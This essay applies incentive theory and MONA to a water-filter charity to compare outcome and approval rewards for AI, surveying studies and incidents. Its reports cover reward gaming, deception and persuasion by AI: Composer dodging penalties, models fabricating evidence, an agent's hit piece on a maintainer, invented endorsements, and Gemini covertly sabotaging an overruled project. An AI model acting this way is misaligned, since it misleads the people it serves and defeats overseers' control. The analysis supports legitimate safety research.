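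Some evidence suggests that employers behave this way. In the American electronics industry, firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern, but it was not the only theory of why firms hire their own staff. There is also plenty of evidence that strong bonuses can go wrong. Holmström describes how managers at Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet daily sales goals, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties.

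### The engineer becomes the person to persuade

None of these methods removes people from the AI's reward entirely. Even when MONA's theorem holds, the AI has an incentive to influence whoever gives approval, so an AI that isn't rewarded for winning over the ministry may still be rewarded for winning over the engineer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and add that letting the agent argue for its action before the overseer scores it makes this kind of reward hacking more likely.

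An engineer is better in that position than a villager because engineers can run tests. But engineers also get tired, defer to confident reports and like designs that resemble their own. Over thousands of training rounds, an AI could learn these weaknesses without planning to.

One reply is to use several approvers. If a slanted report misleads each of three engineers one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, it misleads a majority only about 10% of the time. But three engineers who read the same report will probably make the same mistake, so the second and third add little. Giving them different information would help more. One engineer could score the design from the raw test data without seeing the report, and another could test a filter in water from a real well.

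The approvers' pay matters too. If the charity gives the engineer a bonus for every filter sold, the engineer has a reason to approve whatever sells, and the AI will learn to design for sales. The bonus would then bring back outcome reward, even though the AI's training never used a sales figure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on hard-to-measure work suggests paying the approver a flat salary.

The charity can also combine MONA with the path-specific calculation by instead asking the engineer to forecast how many wells the design would clean if 30% of households adopted it. Then neither a pitch to the households nor a familiar appearance should earn approval, and the charity needs no simulator to produce the score. However, the engineer has to assume 30% adoption, which is hard for someone who privately thinks that nobody will buy A.

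### A single persuasive report

MONA's main protection applies to plans that need at least two steps, such as writing an easy test and then passing it. In the simplest version of the filter project, the AI submits one design with one flattering report and leaves. This is a single step, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the report is honest. Farquhar and colleagues are clear that MONA doesn't solve single-step reward hacking. In the coding experiment, the agent could also cheat in one step by writing the expected answers into its program.

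They argue that people can catch single-step cheating more easily, and advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the charity, this could mean scoring the choice of material, the flow rate and the report separately. An engineer who has already scored the filter from the data has less reason to be swayed by the report. But more steps take more of the engineer's time, and someone has to forecast how useful a material will be before there is a filter to test.

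A fixed form for the test results, with no space for anything else, also helps. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention earlier work by Milgrom and John Roberts that recommends restricting communication within firms, because employees otherwise spend time lobbying their managers. The form is a mild restriction of the same kind.

Forms can leave out things that people need to know. If the AI's data suggest that the filter will clog in iron-rich water and the form has no box for iron, the charity may not find out until the filters have failed. A free-text box for known problems, but none for advantages, would solve most of this problem, but an AI that submits both designs could still use that box to list every small fault in the one it has learned to avoid.

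### The price of ignoring results

In theory, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent performs as well as the best possible agent if it has a perfect forecast of future reward, and at least as well as an expert if the approval reward correctly values what that expert would go on to achieve. But real overseers misjudge some good ideas. The researchers' example is a move that the AI system AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have scored it badly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The researchers propose MONA for future systems whose plans people can't reliably check, rather than for today's systems, whose mistakes people can still usually find and fix.

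When the score holds adoption at 30%, the AI submits A, and the result for the charity depends on its own staff. If they do nothing to promote A, the charity ends up with 115 fewer clean wells in every 1,000 than it would have had with B. If they present A as well as the AI's pitch would have done, it ends up with 170 more than with B. The method therefore suits a charity that is good at enrolment better than one that hoped the AI would make up for its weaknesses.

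The loss of feedback from users is harder to measure. The families in Bangladesh knew things about their filters that the official tests had missed, and an AI can't learn from those families directly if its reward doesn't depend on what they report. Holmström gives reasons not to overrate such feedback. Unhappy customers speak up more often than happy ones, some people have just had a bad day, and some important customers never find the time to reply. An AI trained on complaints would therefore learn to please the people who make them rather than users as a whole.

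People can also read feedback that the AI's reward leaves out, and turn complaints into requirements for the next filter. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction and rare in home remodelling, and they attribute this to commercial buyers being better able to specify and check quality. Likewise, the more of its users' needs a charity can write down, the more safely it can give strong rewards for meeting the specification.

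Users will still notice some things that nobody manages to write down, and writing down the rest takes time. Ignoring results may still matter little for village wells, since their results arrive too slowly to train most models anyway. Software companies would lose far more by ignoring results. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, already trains its models on how users respond.

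## Do models rewarded through human decisions learn to work on people?

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is probably the closest real counterpart to a filter AI trained on outcome reward. Programmers ask it to change their code and then keep or discard the result, so its score depends on what people decide about technical work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training, which Cursor was running in 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

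Developers mostly train coding models on simulated computers. Users are much harder to simulate, so Cursor trains its Composer model on sessions with real ones. It releases a version, turns billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions into reward, and adjusts the model. If the new version does well enough on a set of standard tests, it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

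Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different users. After the training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These look like small but real improvements. Both figures measure what users did, though, and a programmer may keep an edit because it works or because the bug hasn't shown up yet. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a bug that appears a month later comes too late to affect that feedback.

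Composer also learned two tricks. The first exploited the software, not people. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to open a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted.

The other trick did involve people. Composer put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. In a made-up scoring example, an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 if the user rejects it. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then earns 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2 on average, while a question earns 0, so the model asks. Cursor was monitoring how often Composer edited code, saw the rate falling, and changed the reward.

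This is a very mild way of working on people. Composer is supposed to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so no single question would have looked wrong to users. A filter AI could do the same by asking the charity for more groundwater measurements whenever it expected the ministry to turn down its design. Jackson and colleagues give no example of Composer flattering users or overselling its code, but they don't report measuring either.

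Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real, because people trying to get work done will complain, and so each attempted cheat becomes a sort of bug report. That seems right for cheats that annoy people. But a cheat that satisfied users would raise the score and look like progress. To find it, Cursor would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on users' reactions.

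### Programs that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes such a measure. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model to score well with a second model that imitates human raters. The trained models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards, but real people judged the results.

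The programming half of the study is closest to filter design. In a pilot, people checking programs mostly wrote and ran two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a simple stand-in for a human checker. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, without knowing whether the trained or the untrained model had written it.

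The students accepted the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the untrained model's, though the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, they accepted 29.6% of the untrained model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being careless.

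The students saw only the problem and the program, not a report, so the trained model must have misled them through the program itself, much as the charity's AI could by submitting design B. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read. Students therefore relied more on running tests, and the programs tended to pass the tests that students thought of. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the evaluator's first test.

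Wen and colleagues also trained a version, reported in an appendix, that earned reward only when a program passed the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem. More of its programs were correct, the students mistook its incorrect programs for correct ones much less often, and their confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

This comes closest to a direct comparison between rewarding a model for what people accept and rewarding it for meeting a specification, and specification reward did much better. Strictly speaking, though, both programming runs used specification reward, because a fixed test determined the score each time, and the first specification was a bad one. Similarly, a charity whose laboratory test covers only what an inspector would think to check could train an AI to build filters that satisfy inspectors.

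### A disputed result on question answering

The other half of the study rewarded the model more directly for persuading people. The model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models trained on people's past ratings. With the first, evaluators who had three minutes per question accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. With the second, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model invented more convincing statistics, quoted selectively, and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

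In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the code and found serious problems with this half. The software had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check the answer.

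They reran one of the two versions with a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and used a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. The result reversed, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. In the original, it had stayed close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design, since real judges are also short of time and information.

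The critique makes the original figures for question answering a poor guide to ordinary training, but it weakens the programming result less. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. However, Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training or repeat the study with human evaluators. The version rewarded for passing every test presumably worked under the same limits, and it misled people much less.

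The rerun is also useful for the charity. When the model could find the right answer and the judge could check it, being right was the easiest way to win approval. An AI that has to say how long a filter will last without data on iron in the groundwater is like the model with the shortened story, because it lacks the information to be accurate but can still be convincing.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the question-answering model only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often said they were unsure. That would be a problem for a chatbot, but for the charity it is close to the intended division of labour, which leaves persuasion to people.

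Some researchers already reward technical work for its predicted reception. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) pairs articles from the same field and year and trains a model to predict from their titles and abstracts which gets more citations. It then uses that model's score to train another model to propose research ideas. A survey, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), describes CycleResearcher, which writes manuscripts and is rewarded by a model that imitates reviewers' scores. Citations and good reviews are kinds of adoption. Better research should get more of both, but so might a better abstract for the same idea, and a score based on titles and abstracts would not easily distinguish the two.

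### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

Other experiments reward models only for persuading people, so they probably exaggerate how much an AI would learn to persuade if it also had a filter to design.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October, turned historical trials into a game. The model being trained plays the prosecutor and receives a list of evidence from a case at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger model plays a juror who can't see the list. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror states a probability of convicting. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,

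reward = juror's final belief − juror's starting belief

The basic instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. The main experiments trained models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps.

A stubborn juror starts with a 10% chance of convicting. The larger model raised that chance by 37 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards, while the smaller model raised it by 49 points before and 86 afterwards. After training, both models therefore left the juror about 96% in favour of conviction. The number of claims per game with no basis in the evidence rose from about one to more than six. The habit of making such claims carried over to games the models had not trained on, in which they sold houses or gave nutrition advice.

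False information appeared in 73% of games after training with a neutral juror, whose belief starts at 50%, and in nearly all games after training with a stubborn one. One possible reason is that the model has more to gain from a stubborn juror, whose belief can rise by up to 90 percentage points rather than 50. If the same holds in ministries, an AI rewarded for outcomes would have the strongest incentive to invent evidence when dealing with the most sceptical official. But that official should also be the most likely to ask for proof, which the simulated juror could not do.

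Honest methods worked too. Wei and colleagues classified the techniques in 8,800 transcripts and adjusted for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and simply telling the juror what to believe were among the techniques most closely linked to larger changes in belief, but logical argument was also linked to larger changes. This correlation doesn't show how much honest argument the training added, but it suggests that a prosecutor could have earned more reward by arguing better. The reward didn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first.

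Some of the false claims may not have been lies. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, later versions were worse at spotting them than earlier ones. The researchers then trained models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many dishonest techniques as before. An AI that can recognise that its report on a filter is misleading may therefore submit it anyway if the reward for doing so hasn't changed.

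Telling the model which techniques were forbidden helped at first. So did training it on honest examples beforehand, but it soon went back to its old methods as training continued to reward persuasion. The model sometimes listed the forbidden techniques in its written reasoning just before using them.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 from the reward for each dishonest technique a judging model found, as much as the prosecutor would gain by moving the juror 30 percentage points. This penalty and a list of permitted techniques together cut dishonest techniques by a little over half. Adding honest examples from a stronger model cut them by 72% for the smaller model and about 61% for the larger one. The models ended up less persuasive than those trained without the penalty, but more persuasive than they had been at the start.

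Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts did. This may be partly because the formula penalizes each technique only once per game, so after the first invented claim, the next five add no penalty. A charity could instead penalize every false statement in a report, because it has the test data to check them against, but that would still do nothing about an honest report on design B.

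### Shoppers, voters and gullible users

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, chose between two competing messages, and the training favoured the messages that won. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

False claims in one model's social media posts rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, which is still a bad result but sounds less dramatic than a 188.6% increase. The other model's false claims fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, education and income, false claims in election statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Misleading sales pitches became more common with both audiences.

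Most of the sales gain from one training method came from something the test for misrepresentation did not flag, such as clearer writing or exaggeration too vague to count as false. Meta's Llama model, trained this way, beat its untrained version 55.93% of the time, 5.93 points above an even split. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if each extra misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would add only 0.32 points.

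Dishonesty can increase with almost no gain in win rate. Under the simpler training method, the other model, Qwen, raised its win rate by only 0.08 points, while its misleading pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15.

El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model's sales writing on real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy the product than the untrained model's would, which is very close to the simulated result. Training on simulated customers can therefore teach a model to influence real ones, at least when they aren't spending money. A filter AI trained on simulated villagers could probably learn to influence real villagers in the same way.

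In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied chatbots rewarded for ratings from simulated users. They mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters and repeated the work with models of up to 27 billion. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues. The critics accept that rewarding models for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how far one experiment showed this happening.

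One task, booking a ticket, resembles a handover. The booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through or to suggest the trip wasn't a good idea. Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but became better at talking people out of them, which is harder to notice.

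In another experiment, most users of a therapy chatbot rated good advice highly, while a small group rewarded encouragement of their worst ideas. Even when that group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background and to give harmful advice only to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found nothing unusual. Mixing safety data into the training helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

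The experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a reward averaged over many people can teach a model to treat a few of them very differently. The simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how common such users are. The experiments also measured harmful conduct, not whether honest advice became more persuasive. An AI designing for many ministries might submit the reliable filter to most of them and the familiar one to the few that don't run their own tests. A charity that looked only at the average quality of its designs could easily miss this. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could make the product better but would also let the model learn the habits of one group of reviewers.

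### Advertisements that real people clicked on

The largest of these trials involved real advertisers and real Facebook users. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest wording for advertisers. Meta, which owns Facebook, had records of past advertisements in which only the text changed, while the picture and target audience stayed the same. From these, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which text got more clicks, then trained the writing model to score well with it.

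For ten weeks in 2024, they gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one that imitated well-written advertisements. About 3.3% of views led to a click with the new model, compared with about 3.1% with the other, a relative increase of 6.7%. The evidence for this difference is reasonable but not overwhelming (p = 0.03).

So rewarding a model for people's past decisions can make it better at influencing other people's later decisions. The trial measured clicks but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra clicks came from clearer wording or from exaggeration. Jiang and colleagues don't mention accuracy among the study's limitations, though they do list creativity and following the advertiser's instructions.

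Advertisers had to approve every text before it ran, and they could edit or ignore the suggestions. They created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements with the new model, which suggests that they liked what it wrote. Their approval isn't much of a check on persuasion, because advertisers also want clicks.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later version could weight the predicted click rate by how likely advertisers are to choose the text. This seems sensible, since it would spare advertisers suggestions they don't want. But the model's reward would then also depend on the decisions of the people who approve its work.

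### How much of this applies to a filter

The studies differ in whose reactions set the reward, and in who judged what the model produced.

| Study | What set the reward | Who judged the result | Parameters | Did honest persuasion rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Real users' reactions | Real users | Undisclosed | Not measured |
| Wen and colleagues | Imitations of human checkers | Real evaluators | 7 billion | Acceptance rose, accuracy barely did |
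| Wei and colleagues | A simulated juror | The simulated juror | Mainly 4 and 8 billion | Unclear, though honest methods also worked |
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | Simulated audiences, and real people for some sales pitches | 8 billion | Probably |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Simulated users and judging models | Mostly 8 billion, up to 27 billion | Not measured |
| Jiang and colleagues | A model trained on real clicks | Real Facebook users | 7 billion | Not measured |

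The companies that trained models on real people's behaviour did not report on honesty, while the studies that found the most dishonesty used simulated people. Only the question-answering experiments of Wen and colleagues used both a reward based on real ratings and a measure of accuracy, and when Chandna and colleagues repaired and reran one of them, they got the opposite result. The case that outcome reward teaches models to deceive real people therefore currently depends on combining the companies' results with those from simulated people.

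It is still a fairly good case, because the same pattern appears in very different tasks. Models learned to mislead people about things those people couldn't check, such as evidence the juror never saw, an error message hidden from the traveller, or a tangled program that a student had ten minutes to read. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment fits too, since the model that decided on each loan saw only the summary. When both models could see the full story, accuracy went up instead. This is a further reason to give the raw test results to whoever decides on the filter.

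An AI rewarded for outcomes could most easily mislead the charity in its predictions about people, because forecasts of adoption are much harder to check than arsenic removal.

Wells are slow to show results, but this protects the charity less than it seems to, because Meta's method learns from existing records. A developer could train a reward model on old filter proposals, labelled by whether ministries approved them. Proposals that differ only in wording must be rare, since ministries don't test several versions of a report as advertisers do. The reward model would therefore mix up good engineering, good writing and local politics, and the AI would learn to supply whichever was easiest.

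Nearly all the models were small, and it isn't obvious which way size would shift the results. A more capable model is better at engineering, so it has less need to cover up a poor filter, but it is also better at predicting what an official wants to hear. Wei and colleagues list larger models as a topic for future studies.

None of these studies gave a model a choice between a better design and a more acceptable one and then rewarded it if real people adopted what it chose. The tangled programs come closest, since people accepted them without any argument from the model, but the model wasn't withholding a better program. The studies also didn't use human staff to persuade the audience on the model's behalf. In the invented figures for the wells, good staff make the reliable filter the better choice even for an AI on outcome reward, but that prediction is untested.

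Researchers could test this cheaply with software. They could ask a model for a tool that cleans up spreadsheets, where one method is more reliable and another looks like what office workers already use. They could reward one copy of the model for passing a thorough test and another for how many offices still use the tool a month later. Half of the offices would get the tool with a message from the model, and half without one. In half of each group, a trained member of staff would introduce the tool. If the copy rewarded for use chose the familiar method even when it could send no message, banning the model from promoting its tool would not be enough. If that copy switched to the reliable method once it had learned that capable staff would introduce the tool, then leaving people to win users over would have improved the design as well as limited the AI's part in persuasion.

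## Do AI agents on technical jobs try to win people over unprompted?

In February 2026 an AI agent with a coding job published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained the agent on whether people accepted its work.

The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The main account is Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts written as the story unfolded. Shambaugh had found a small possible speed improvement, measured it and written up the solution. Making the change would have been quicker, but Shambaugh wanted to leave an easy first task for a newcomer. Instead, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted the change. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions and tools on a computer.

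Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code to limit the burden on its volunteers. The project also wants to train new contributors, and coaching an agent doesn't help with that. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh for "gatekeeping". It added, "Judge the code, not the coder," according to a post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's blog post was about 1,100 words long and mixed research on Shambaugh with invented facts. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

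Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimated that roughly a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This suggests that the attack persuaded some readers, but it did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the change whoever had sent it.

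The objection was to the contributor, so better code could not have resolved it. The agent could drop the matter, find a person to take over the change, or try to persuade Shambaugh. An AI designing filters would be in the same position if a ministry refused all designs made by AIs.

### What the operator had told the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh published, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its main job was to find and fix bugs and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to watch for mentions of itself, respond to issues and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it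 was posted. After the complaints came in, the operator only told the agent to act more professionally.

At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent reads a "soul" document that describes its personality. This agent's document described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when the line about standing down was added. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

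Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. Activity records show continuous work at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack eight hours in. The research and writing also came too fast for a person, and the operator's prose looks quite different. But the operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout, and may have made up the soul document. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this alone, but noted that prompting one to do it is trivial.

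These odds are a judgement by the person who investigated most closely, not a calculation. The 59 hours are strong evidence against a human posing as an AI, but much weaker evidence against a human who typed one line in the eighth hour. Shambaugh reasonably treats the apology as a sign that the operator was not a troll, but it doesn't show what the agent was doing when it wrote the attack. Breunig (2026) goes further in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, arguing that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

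Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy makes little difference, since easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. That is right for whoever might be the next target. The degree of autonomy matters more for judging the division of labour between people and AI, but even the 75% scenario is weaker evidence than it looks, because no such division was in place. The operator had given the agent the adoption work along with the coding. The agent submitted the fixes, answered the reviewers and ran the publicity, and when a decision came back to the operator, the operator returned it unread.

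No outcome reward is known to have been involved either, unlike in Cursor's training of Composer. The case shows what can happen when an agent is trying to get a result accepted, has somewhere to publish, has been encouraged to hold its ground, and has nobody reading its drafts. If the refusal had gone to the operator, the operator would have had to write the attack personally or drop the matter, and most people would drop it over a minor speed improvement.

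### A benefits calculator and 300 emails

The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which AI agents from several companies each get a computer and internet access, share a chat, and pursue open-ended goals. In 2025 its organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One agent, Claude Opus 4.1, built a tool that tells people which benefits they may qualify for. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how all the Claude agents then set out to promote the tool by emailing charities.

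Nobody had told the agents to write to charities, but their goal of reducing poverty gave them a reason to, because a benefits tool can't reduce poverty if nobody uses it. Another of their goals was to create a "popular" puzzle game, so attracting players was part of the assignment. The organisers stated the outcome they wanted in the instructions, and the agents promoted their work without any known reward for achieving it.

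Over two weeks, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone. One charity, Heifer International, answered and declined twice, to two different agents. Opus 4.1 took its refusal calmly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which gave them "social proof". The claim grew over the following emails. Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally", even though it had a correct note of the refusal in its memory.

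Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning. In the puzzle campaign, most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first, but after five to ten emails they began claiming that teachers used the game every day and making up user numbers. One agent wrote in its reasoning only that the numbers would "demonstrate relevance". This looks more like a habit than a plan, though finding out where such a habit came from would require the agents' training records.

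The false claims were mostly about who else had adopted the tool, not how well it worked. A charity that checked its AI's report against the laboratory data would miss such a claim. It would have to ask Heifer whether it had adopted the tool.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. This is a counterexample, but a small one, because the Claude agents only started to drift from the truth at about seven emails. GPT-5 also sent seven and invented endorsements in some of them.

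### When people set a rule

At Christmas 2025, the Village's agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and they sent unrequested thank-you emails to well-known programmers. One recipient, Rob Pike, a creator of the Go language, was furious. The organisers then told the agents not to send unsolicited email. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) quotes one organiser, Adam Binksmith, as saying that the agents were taking this on board and "switching their approach completely". Willison first thought removing the agents' email accounts would be safer, but then realised that an agent with a web browser can open a new one. Likewise, the charity can't stop its AI from contacting the ministry by cancelling one account if the AI can still browse the web.

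In spring 2026 the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders under a stricter rule against unsolicited outreach to humans. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a blog post by one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), reports that the ban included some posts on other people's websites and had forced a major change of strategy. The organisers also added a tool for requesting approval of such outreach. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, an AI-written summary of the period, a bug lost the first day's requests and approvals were slow afterwards. When a supporter complained that a thank-you letter generator felt like lying, the agents fixed it.

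The agents raised $510 from 17 donors, against $1,984 the year before. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to lower interest among human spectators, who had been the chief donors in 2025. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, so the drop doesn't show that the rule reduced donations. Fundraising is itself a persuasion task, so the only useful evidence here is that the agents worked within the limit while people were watching.

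### A technical test with a person in the way

In July 2026 agents put pressure on people while pursuing a goal unrelated to adoption. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could solve a security challenge by retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' misuse filters and left the agents' internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

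In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, which it appears to have mistaken for part of the challenge. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the agent's summarised reasoning, which includes a plan to delay one fake endorsement so that it would look independent. The maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not forbidden deception either.

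| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Not all of these actions involved persuading anyone, and most came from a single line of activity by one agent. So the table overstates how often agents tried to win people over, even under these permissive conditions. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, which led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. In other runs, the agent had what it needed and still acted outside the task.

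This case is a bigger problem for the division of labour than MJ Rathbun's. The challenge measured success with a fixed technical test, much like a specification. The agent tried to persuade a person because it believed that person was keeping it from passing. Specification reward removes an AI's stake in people's decisions only if nobody's decision can affect the test result. A filter AI with internet access might write to the laboratory technician and ask for another run with cleaner water. The charity therefore has to keep its AI away from the people who run the test as well as from the ministry.

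Developers have taken the incident seriously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low because of uncertainty after recent incidents in security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four further kinds of behaviour, with minimal effects. Three concern software flaws and access limits, and in the fourth, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. On this evidence, agents that overstep bypass technical barriers more often than they try to influence people, though developers may also find technical breaches easier to spot.

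### What an agent may do after losing an argument

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the main research agent on a project that will remove certain internal representations from a model. It has objected twice, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting in the discussion channel.

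Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one transcript, it reasoned that cancelling the job would only alert the team, who would restart it. Instead, it replaced a file so that the run appeared to succeed while doing nothing, and reported no problems. It admitted the change when the lead asked about it directly.

The restriction on posting kept Gemini from arguing its case, and it got its way through the technical work instead. In the wells example, an AI on outcome reward does much the same when it submits design B after the charity bans pitches. The resemblance is only partial, because Gemini was objecting to the project, not trying to get anything adopted. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini said it suspected it was being tested. Ten of the other eleven models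 never interfered covertly, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. Even so, Gemini's behavior contrasts sharply with the fundraiser, where the same model reported changing its strategy to fit a rule against contacting people.

In a second scenario, an agent contacts outsiders for their own good. GPT-5.5 is working on the laptop of a founder who is closing a company, and finds signs that the founder is cheating investors. In some runs it helps hide the evidence. In one it leaks the facts to a lawyer and, after the founder tells it to stop, warns the investors not to rely on the figures. Many people would approve of that. A water charity that knew its filters were failing and kept quiet would be in the founder's position. A strict ban on contact with the ministry would protect the charity from exposure as well as the ministry from pitches.

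Agents that can't do something themselves may soon be able to pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs for people, and marketing campaigns are among the most frequent. The site shows little more than that the opportunity exists. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a researcher's count of 779 listings, of which 676 were labeled "human" and 72 were labeled as an agent or bot. The public data can't confirm these labels.

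### Records that would explain an agent's behaviour

An agent that puts pressure on someone may be following an instruction, playing a role or using a strategy that training has rewarded. A published attack looks the same in all three cases, so investigators need other records to tell which one applies.

Checking for an instruction requires every message from the operator and a dated history of the soul document, which Shambaugh publicly asked for. An operator could forge both. Logs held by the companies whose models ran the agent would be harder to fake, but MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several companies so that none of them saw everything.

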